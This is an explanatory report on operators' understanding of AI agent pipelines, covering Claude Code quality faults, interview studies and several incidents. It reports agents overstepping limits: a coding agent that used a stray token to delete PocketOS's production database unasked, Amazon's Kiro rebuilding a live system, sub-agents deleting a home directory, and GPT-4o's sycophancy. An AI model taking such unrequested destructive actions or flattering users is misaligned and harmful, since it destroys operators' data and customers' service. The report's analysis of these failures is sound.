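Later figures suggest that some people now let agents work alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how long each turn lasts. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat by mid-February.

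Experienced users let the agent act without any approvals more often. People with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). That fits Anthropic's interpretation, but nobody can tell from the logs how many mistakes the same users missed.

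Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved where the agent's work was probably hardest to follow. Claude, Anthropic's model, made these classifications, and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. A customer's staff might also review the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

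None of this directly contradicts Pan and colleagues, because minutes and steps are different measures, and a programmer sitting in front of Claude Code is in a different position from a company running a refund service. Anthropic, which supplies the model, knows little about how its customers' pipelines are put together. It could not measure their run lengths because it has no reliable way to tell which separate requests belong to the same run.

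A participant told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. When their context windows overflowed, the sub-agents lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory, which holds the user's personal files. A limit of ten steps or a cap on the number of sub-agents would probably have stopped the agent early.

### Code that arrives faster than understanding

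An in-house harness is weaker evidence than it was in 2025 that someone on the team has ever understood the code, because a model may now have written most of it. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, all of whom built coding agents or the infrastructure for them. Eighteen also used coding agents in their daily work. One participant had not written a line of code by hand for six months, but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

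Reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code. One participant said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. Reading 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading more than eight lines a minute without a pause. At one organisation, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate.

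The code can also be harder to read than code written by a person. Participants said that agents tend to add new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them. One participant found the same thousand lines in two places and a function that nothing used. The agent had not removed the old version, so a reader had to understand both.

Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, which a team takes on when it knowingly accepts code that it cannot yet explain, change or maintain safely. A participant under pressure to deliver compared such code to a landmine that might explode eventually. In the web server upgrade described in the previous section, by contrast, the engineers did not know that their understanding was wrong. A team that knows which code it does not understand can at least limit what that code is allowed to do.

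Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 other builders to test their findings. These builders broadly supported all six challenges identified in the interviews, including comprehension debt, but were less convinced by the two remedies for it. One is to hand bugs back to a coding agent and run the old tests on its repairs, which 54% rated as effective. The other is to keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to regenerate the software, and to treat any particular version of the code as replaceable, which 67% rated as effective. By comparison, 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits through permissions, sandboxes and human authorisation instead of prompts. Lyu and colleagues conclude that comprehension debt remains unresolved.

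Neither remedy restores anyone's understanding of the code. Returning bugs to an agent makes the team more dependent on it. Regenerating software still requires someone to understand the specification, and it assumes that the specification contains what matters, which Naur would have disputed. One of the interviewees similarly said that developers pass on some knowledge only by word of mouth, and that the model behind a coding agent "has no way to ask" why someone wrote the code as they did.

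Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, where coding agents and pressure to ship may both be unusually strong. The harness of a small refund pipeline may be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, even if an AI wrote it. Interviews also cannot measure how much understanding developers lose. That would require experiments that test people on code an AI wrote for them.

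### "Change nothing, change everything"

A team that fully understands its own code can still find that it no longer knows how its agent will behave after the supplier updates the model. Lyu and colleagues call this effect "change nothing, change everything". The phrase reverses an older principle of machine-learning engineering that changing anything changes everything, meaning that a small change to one component can affect a whole system.

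Even a better model can cause problems, because builders often add rules and fallbacks to compensate for an earlier model's weaknesses. Suppose the shop's old model sometimes forgot the policy check, so the harness repeats the instruction to check the policy before every action. A newer model that follows instructions more literally might run the check five times per refund. Customers would wait longer, and the shop's team would find nothing in its own recent changes to explain the delay. One participant compared such outdated workarounds to shackles that hold back a stronger model. Lyu and colleagues advise teams to keep these workarounds separate from the durable parts of the harness, and 68% of survey respondents rated this practice effective.

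In 2025, Pan and colleagues found that some teams responded more cautiously, keeping an older model running alongside its replacement because their prompts and tests depended on the older model's behavior. Concern about updates also discouraged retraining, since a team would have to repeat the expensive work for each new version. Keeping an old model works only while the supplier still offers it, and it doesn't protect against changes to other bought components, such as the ones behind three faults in Claude Code in March and April 2026.

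A team has to measure its agent's behaviour regularly to notice a silent change, and the measurements are noisy. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants could run the same model, harness and version twice, get different scores, and not know whether chance or a design flaw was responsible. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 independent test cases with a probability of 90%. Its score has a standard deviation of three points, so it could easily get 93 on Monday and 87 on Tuesday even if nothing had changed. A real fall from 90% to 87% would be very hard to detect in a single run. The team could repeat the test many times, but every run costs money, and the same participant considered a full test after each change too expensive.

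Teams respond by testing a representative subset first, using smaller models where they can, and monitoring results in live use. About 75% of respondents rated these ways of controlling cost as effective, and 78% approved of testing in layers. Testing in layers means evaluating the smallest parts that can be judged separately, preferring checks that code can run, and using a model as a judge only when necessary. A simple pipeline makes this testing easier. The shop could test the policy checker alone on a few hundred old cases, and any change in its rulings could be traced to one model and one prompt.

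### Teams of experts and construction sites

Builders also differ in how they picture their agents. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with systems of several agents. Eight had technical jobs and five had other roles, such as product management or design. Many described a team of experts with different skills. Another suggested a construction site with a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter, or a business with a front office that meets the customer and a back office that does the work. Others pictured conventional software, with small functions that take one input and return a predictable output.

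The same group reported that their agents were often unpredictable. Agents got stuck in unproductive loops, and one agent's error could become another's input. Some participants observed that the number of possible paths grew quickly as they added agents. One described many agents as black boxes whose actions were hard to trace. These participants knew that they did not fully understand their systems, and several wanted fixed points at which a person would step in.

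Picturing agents as human colleagues can mislead an operator even when the picture gets every role right. In a human team, a reviewer who doubted an $84 refund for a mug could look up the order. The reviewer in the refund pipeline has no access to the order record, but an operator who thinks of it as a careful colleague may assume that it checks the price there. Picturing the agents as software can also mislead, because it encourages an operator to expect the same output every time. Naik and colleagues did not check whether the participants' pictures matched their systems, all of which were prototypes or internal tools.

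### What builders' own accounts cannot establish

None of these interview studies and surveys tested whether builders described their pipelines correctly. Some answers are probably reliable anyway, because a team knows whether it uses a framework and can look up a step limit it set in code. Builders are more likely to be wrong about what a credential permits or how the agent will handle an unusual case. The engineers who accidentally upgraded several hundred web servers would presumably have described their setup confidently in a survey beforehand.

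Lyu and colleagues checked their interpretations by sending a draft to 15 of the interviewees. Eight replied, and all of them agreed with the findings. This is good evidence that the researchers understood what the interviewees told them, but it doesn't show that the interviewees understood their agents.

The studies also focus on people who build agents. A support supervisor who approves refunds, or a manager who bought a finished product, might give very different answers. A short pipeline may help them less than it helps builders, because it is easy to follow only for someone who can see its steps.

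A direct test would compare what operators say with what their pipelines do. Researchers could ask the shop's team to list every tool and permission, then check the list against the actual settings. They could ask the team to predict the results of 50 new cases before running them, or plant a wrong price in one summary and time how long the team takes to find the cause. They could also ask what else would change if the refund period were shorter, then shorten it in a test copy. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up to their interviews and survey.

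## Three faults in Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic took weeks to work out why users found Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, although its engineers can read every line of the harness and its staff use the product themselves. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's postmortem of 23 April, attributed the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. The API, through which other companies' programs call the model directly, worked normally throughout.

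| Change | Start | End | Days | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes overlapped in time and affected different groups of users. On 1 April, the model reasoned less for users with default settings, and users who returned to a session after a long break could lose the model's earlier reasoning. Some users had both problems, while those who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle had neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its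 tests reproduced the problems.

### A default that favoured speed

Claude can reason in writing before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's usage limit. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. It explained the choice in a dialog inside the program and announced it in the release notes (Anthropic's *Changelog*, 2026).

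Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and some of them probably never noticed the setting. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) defended medium effort as the best balance for most users. One person replied that they had not known about the new default until the output got much worse, and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

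Anthropic's records give different dates for the end of this change. According to the postmortem, the company reversed it on 7 April, but the release notes for that day mention only business customers and people who pay by usage. The notes for 22 April list the same reversal for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. The company may have reversed it earlier for these subscribers through a change on its servers, but anyone trying to find the cause of a bad week would need the actual date.

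### How the model lost its earlier reasoning

While Claude Code works on a task, the harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation and sends it back with each new request. That reasoning is the model's only record of why it made an edit or called a tool.

Processing a long conversation again for every request would take a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers use prompt caching: they store the processed text for a while and reuse it if the next request begins in the same way. After a period without activity, the servers discard the stored text. The next request is then a cache miss, and the servers must process the whole conversation from the start. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) gives an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens in a conversation stays away for an hour and could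 then use a significant part of their usage limit on the next message.

Anthropic's engineers wanted to make coming back cheaper. After an idle hour the cache was gone anyway, so deleting old reasoning at that moment would not cause an extra miss. They planned two steps:

1. When the user returns, the harness tells the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and clear the older ones.
2. On the following turn, the harness stops giving this instruction, and reasoning builds up again as usual.

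Because of a bug, the harness never reached the second step. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request carried the same instruction until the user closed the program. If each turn produces one block of reasoning, the model received only one block on the tenth turn after the break, when it should have received at least the nine written since the user came back.

Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks the agent to fix a crash. The agent rules out the obvious fix because it would break the payment page. Two turns later, that reason is no longer in the model's input. The model still has its edits and tool results, which show what it did but not why, so it may well suggest the obvious fix again. If the programmer sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness treated the message as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the current step. Users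 described the agent as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed its odd choices of tools.

The bug also used up users' limits. Each deletion changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the text stored on the servers, which caused another cache miss. Anthropic believes this explains separate reports of limits running out faster than expected. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had really wanted to cut its own costs. According to the postmortem, the original design was meant to make resuming a conversation cheaper for users as well as faster. But the bug made requests more expensive to process, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate way to save money.

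### Why reviews, tests and daily use missed it

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the whole program, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The program worked as intended on the first turn after a break, so a test could catch the bug only if it simulated an idle hour and then checked at least the first two turns that followed.

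Anthropic says the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API, and the model's extended reasoning. The API correctly carried out an instruction that it should have received only once. Each part looked reasonable when an engineer examined it separately, as did the web servers and log collectors in the snowstorm workshop.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that only Anthropic staff received. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version usually saw nothing wrong. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The release notes list at least 13 versions between 26 March and 10 April, with hundreds of changes, so there were many other possible causes.

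Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, routinely returned to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. He had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic's engineers had some reason to expect such use, because on the day of the faulty change they also released a message suggesting that people returning after 75 minutes or more clear the conversation.

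After finding the bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the code changes that caused it, to see whether a model could have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the repositories needed for context, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that both the reviewer's ability and its access to related code mattered. However, the test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to submit. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the model raised, and Opus 4.7 was released only after the bug was fixed.

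### Finding a harmful line in a prompt

The length limit shows how hard it can be to predict the effect of a sentence that anyone can read. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing to release Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

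During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

In an ablation, engineers run a set of tasks with the full prompt, remove one line, run the tasks again and compare the scores. Measuring small differences takes many runs. A hundred test cases would probably miss a fall from 90% to 87%. Each version needs about 900 independent tasks before that gap is twice the standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Testing a 20-line prompt one line at a time means comparing 21 versions, or nearly 19,000 runs.

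Removing lines one at a time can also miss a problem. If two lines each make a model too brief, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so engineers have to consider the lines together. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. These may have been different lines from the one Anthropic removed.

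A 3% drop on one evaluation does not measure how much worse users' work became. Anthropic doesn't say how large the evaluation was or how many evaluations it ran, and with enough of them, one will show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models. The length limit cannot explain complaints from March, because it was in use for only four days, all in April.

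### What the outside audit got right

Users reported the decline long before Anthropic could explain it. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chip maker AMD, filed the best-known complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub in early April, with data analysis by Ben Vanik. Vanik's copy of the analysis appears in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis from Vanik's logs, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

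The audit's most useful measure is how many files the agent read per edit. The ratio was 6.6 until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. An agent that edits without reading is more likely to break surrounding code or duplicate something that already exists.

| Claim in the audit | What Anthropic's accounts support |
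|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Yes: lower default effort from 4 March, and the caching bug from 26 March |
| The model was reasoning less | In part: the lower default would have this effect |
| The decline began in mid-February | Not in the postmortem, whose first change dates from 4 March |
| Hiding the reasoning from users went with a loss of quality | Cherny replied that this changed only the display |
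| Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy | No: Anthropic denies intentionally degrading its models |

InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely matched the three causes, but the dates suggest a looser match. The audit's data ended on 1 April, so it covered less than a week of the caching bug and none of the length limit. Most of the fall in the reading ratio came before 4 March. Vanik also wrote on Hacker News that he had already set the effort to maximum, in which case the lower default should not have affected him.

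Some of the decline may have come from the audit's methods and circumstances. The percentages imply that the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad one. Vanik also ran more sessions at once, up from one to three in February to ten or more in March, on more projects. The audit counts 173 occasions after 8 March when a script caught the agent stopping early or avoiding responsibility, and none before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such behaviour, so the earlier count of zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent before then.

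Cherny offered another explanation for the February complaints. On the 9th, Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Cherny read five transcripts from another user and reported that every request had used high effort, but that the model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented details such as a version number. Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* confirms that the model may skip reasoning on a request. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results. The postmortem does not cover this possible cause, so its three explanations may not account for every complaint.

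In the audit, an outsider with only stored sessions and a simple ratio could show that an agent was behaving differently, but finding out why required access to the harness's code, the servers and the list of experiments then running.

### How far Anthropic misunderstood its product

Anthropic understood the effort setting. Its engineers measured the effect of lowering the default and correctly expected a small loss of quality and a large gain in speed. They misjudged whether users would prefer speed or quality. Lowering the default was a bad decision, but it is weak evidence that they didn't know how the product worked.

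The caching bug is much stronger evidence, because the engineers failed to predict what their own change would do and then struggled to diagnose it. Cherny first replied to the audit on about 6 April, when the bug had been live for 11 days. He named adaptive thinking and the lower default as the relevant changes and did not mention the deleted reasoning. The team had either not found the bug yet or not confirmed it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, which is understandable because a real fault was still active.

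The engineers knew the length limit carried a risk and tested for it, but their tests were too narrow. They failed one of the four tests of understanding, the ability to change the product without surprises.

In Anthropic's favour, its engineers found all three causes and published enough detail for others to criticise. Once they had located the code behind the caching bug, which kept clearing the reasoning, they could understand the whole fault and repair it. The company has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also plans to roll out more gradually any change that might reduce quality. These measures address the reasons it gave for missing the faults, but they depend on the evaluations being sensitive enough to detect them.

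### Teams that build on the same harness

Other companies build agents with the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that is based on the same harness and that Anthropic lists among the affected products. Suppose the refund shop had used the SDK and kept a session open for each case. The orchestrator decides on a partial refund for the cracked mug, asks for a photo, and gets one the next morning. From then on, the harness deletes the orchestrator's earlier reasoning on every turn, including why it chose a partial refund, even though the shop hasn't changed its own prompts, tools or rules since the week before.

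Reading the release notes would have helped the shop with only one of the three changes. Anthropic announced the lower effort in the notes, but the entries for 26 March and 10 April do not include the deletion of reasoning or its repair, and the entries for 16 April do not include the length limit. The effect was like that of the model updates builders described to Lyu and colleagues, but here Anthropic had changed the harness.

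A team can partly protect itself by choosing settings explicitly. If the shop had set the effort to high, a new default would not have affected it. Staying on a version of the harness from before 26 March would presumably have avoided the caching bug, but a team that froze its version on 1 April would have kept the bug after everyone else received the fix.

Claude Code's behaviour can change even when a team stays on one version, because the program fetches feature flags, switches that Anthropic controls from its servers. According to Anthropic's (2026) release notes, a setting introduced on 6 November lets teams stop fetching these flags without turning off usage reporting. Other recent changes affect what the model receives when a user returns to a conversation after a break. On 30 October, Anthropic extended to two more versions of the product a feature that summarises very long idle conversations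 and can send the summary in place of the conversation once the cache has expired. On 4 November, it removed a fix that had preserved earlier reasoning when users resumed certain old conversations. Teams that read these notes can at least test for the effects.

Such changes may go unnoticed for longer in automated pipelines. A programmer who works with the agent notices bad output and corrects it. In an automated pipeline, a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned, a drop in quality is "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Other users reported that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. The shop might first learn of such a change from customers who received the wrong refund.

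Regular tests can give an earlier warning if they are large enough. In January 2026, users on Hacker News discussed a daily outside test of Claude Code that seemed to show a decline. Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that a fault was introduced into the harness on 26 January and that the team removed it two days later. A co-author of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, pointed out that the test apparently ran only 50 tasks, once a day. If an agent passes about half of them, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of seven percentage points. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, or at least 1,500 runs.

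### Two earlier failures by suppliers

Suppliers had already released changes with unexpected effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

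The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old model the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI describes this as an update to ChatGPT, so pipelines that called a fixed version of the model may not have been affected.

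Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the servers that run the models, so companies could not have avoided them by writing their own harness. The first public notice, which Willison (2025) recorded, described a problem lasting 56.5 hours in late August. Anthropic later identified three overlapping bugs, the earliest from 5 August. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software that picks each next word exclude the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this third bug until engineers removed the workaround.

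Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Seven months later, however, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

How much the 2025 routing bug affected a company depended on where it bought the model. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, and once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests affected peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Two companies with identical prompts, tools and code could therefore have had very different results from the same model.

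## Deleted production systems at PocketOS and Amazon

An agent can do serious harm without a bug in its harness if it can reach something its operator has overlooked. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, did not know the agent could do this. Four months earlier, one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down temporarily after engineers let an agent make changes with broader permissions than the company expected. In both cases, the operators failed the first test of understanding because they could not say what their agent could reach.

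### How one request deleted PocketOS's data

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent came with the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

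To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, but the token could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the production volume was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane lost those too. The newest backup he could recover was three months old.

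Crane says that when he created the token, Railway did not warn him what it could do, and that every Railway token can do everything. The second claim is overstated, because Railway's *Public API Reference* describes both account tokens, which give access to everything the customer owns, and project tokens, which work in only one environment of one project. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that PocketOS had an account token and concedes that Railway's website did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

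A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But a token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access to production. None of the tokens in the reference could be limited to particular operations, such as changing domains, so a token confined to production might still have allowed the deletion.

### How long the data was missing

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry and Crane's post both date the deletion to Friday 24 April. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When Crane wrote the post, 30 hours had passed and PocketOS was already running again from the old backup, so the 30-hour figure in many reports does not measure how long the crisis lasted.

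Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with Monday's date, perhaps because of time zones, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS was therefore without its recent records for about two days. Its software was unusable for less time than that, but Crane does not specify how long.

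A week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still reported that PocketOS was left with the three-month-old backup, although it also quoted Railway as saying that it had restored the data.

The data survived because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. Crane evidently did not know about them, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made Crane's backups look unavailable on screen. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the case.

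### Who knew what at PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

| Party | Knew beforehand | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | It had created a token for domains and stored it in a file | The token could delete volumes, and Railway kept backups elsewhere |
| Cursor, maker of the agent | Its agent could read project files without asking | What the tokens in a customer's files permitted |
| Railway, the infrastructure provider | Account tokens reached everything, the API deleted volumes at once, and their backups went with them | Where PocketOS kept its token, and that an agent could read it |

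Railway had published most of the information Crane lacked. Its *Backups* page includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Months before the incident, tlonny wrote in the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that they often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping production and losing its backups too. Someone suggested keeping a copy elsewhere. In a thread mariocodesforfun started about read-only tokens, another customer wanted them for peace of mind when working with AI agents.

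On 13 April, eleven days before the deletion at PocketOS, another customer sent Railway the same request and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that customers could recover volumes deleted through the website within 48 hours, but that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Yet when Crane reported his loss, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

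Knowledge also seems to have been uneven inside Railway. The customer from 13 April had asked whether Railway's infrastructure held any copy of the data, and the employee who answered in that thread did not mention disaster backups.

According to Cursor's security documentation, the agent can read files without approval unless the user blocks them, which is how it could have found the token. The deletion was a terminal command, and those need the user's approval by default. Either someone had turned approval off, someone approved the command, or the check failed. Crane doesn't say which, but he cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent's actions.

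An engineer with all these documents open could have predicted the danger in a few minutes, but an engineer setting up an agent to work on staging would have needed a reason to check the permissions of a token for web domains.

### Amazon and the Financial Times

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access for 13 hours.

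Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common way to clear a persistent fault from a test system. Doing this to a live system leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon published an unusually sharp rebuttal, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The two sides agree on more than the rebuttal's tone suggests.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
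|---|---|---|
| Involvement of an AI agent | Engineers let Kiro make the changes | Not denied, but a coincidence |
| Decision to delete and recreate | Kiro made it | Not addressed in its public replies |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system used by customers | AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks spending, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as its operator | The engineer's were broader than expected |
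| A second outage | Yes, involving another Amazon agent | Not at AWS |

The clearest factual dispute is over the second outage. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts are consistent on permissions. If an engineer's role was too broad and the agent inherited it, the agent could do more than anyone had intended. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" is an admission that somebody at the company was wrong about what the role allowed. The accounts still differ on what was to blame. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check the newspaper's anonymous sources.

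Amazon operated the agent, built it and provided the infrastructure, but the relevant knowledge was still divided among its staff. The engineers knew they were letting Kiro work without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Kiro's developers knew that it asks for authorisation by default and that users can change this. AWS could have looked up exactly what the role permitted, but apparently nobody did so in time. One senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

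Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

### An expert who delegated the last check

Knowing the system better does not always prevent such a loss. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 learners, and teaches Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. He said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he knew the course platform well enough to change it if someone woke him at night.

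In early 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. To save money, he had the new site share part of the course platform's network, which he later called his first mistake. According to Chandler, the agent accidentally created duplicate infrastructure, then deleted the production database while trying to remove the duplicates. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, traces the loss to a Terraform command the agent ran. Amazon restored the data within 24 hours, after he paid for faster support.

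Grigorev could have listed every component, and he had connected the two projects himself. But he had also let the agent run Terraform's commands for planning, applying and destroying, so he lost a chance to notice what a clean-up would delete. He has since added precautions that don't change the agent itself, including backups in more places, daily tests that the backups work, and protection against deletion.

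### A package inside other packages

Operators may also be unaware of some of the software in their pipeline. LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs get their libraries. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, reported that the altered code stole credentials and could spread through a company's servers.

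FutureSearch, an AI company, noticed the attack because the attackers' code had a bug. The security firm Integrity360 says the code kept copying itself until it crashed FutureSearch's system. Without the bug, the code might have kept collecting passwords unnoticed.

LiteLLM's developers had a hidden dependency of their own: Trivy, a program they used to scan their code for security problems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy and reports that the altered versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, repeats the figure. According to Integrity360's timeline, PyPI did not block downloads until 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first altered version appeared.

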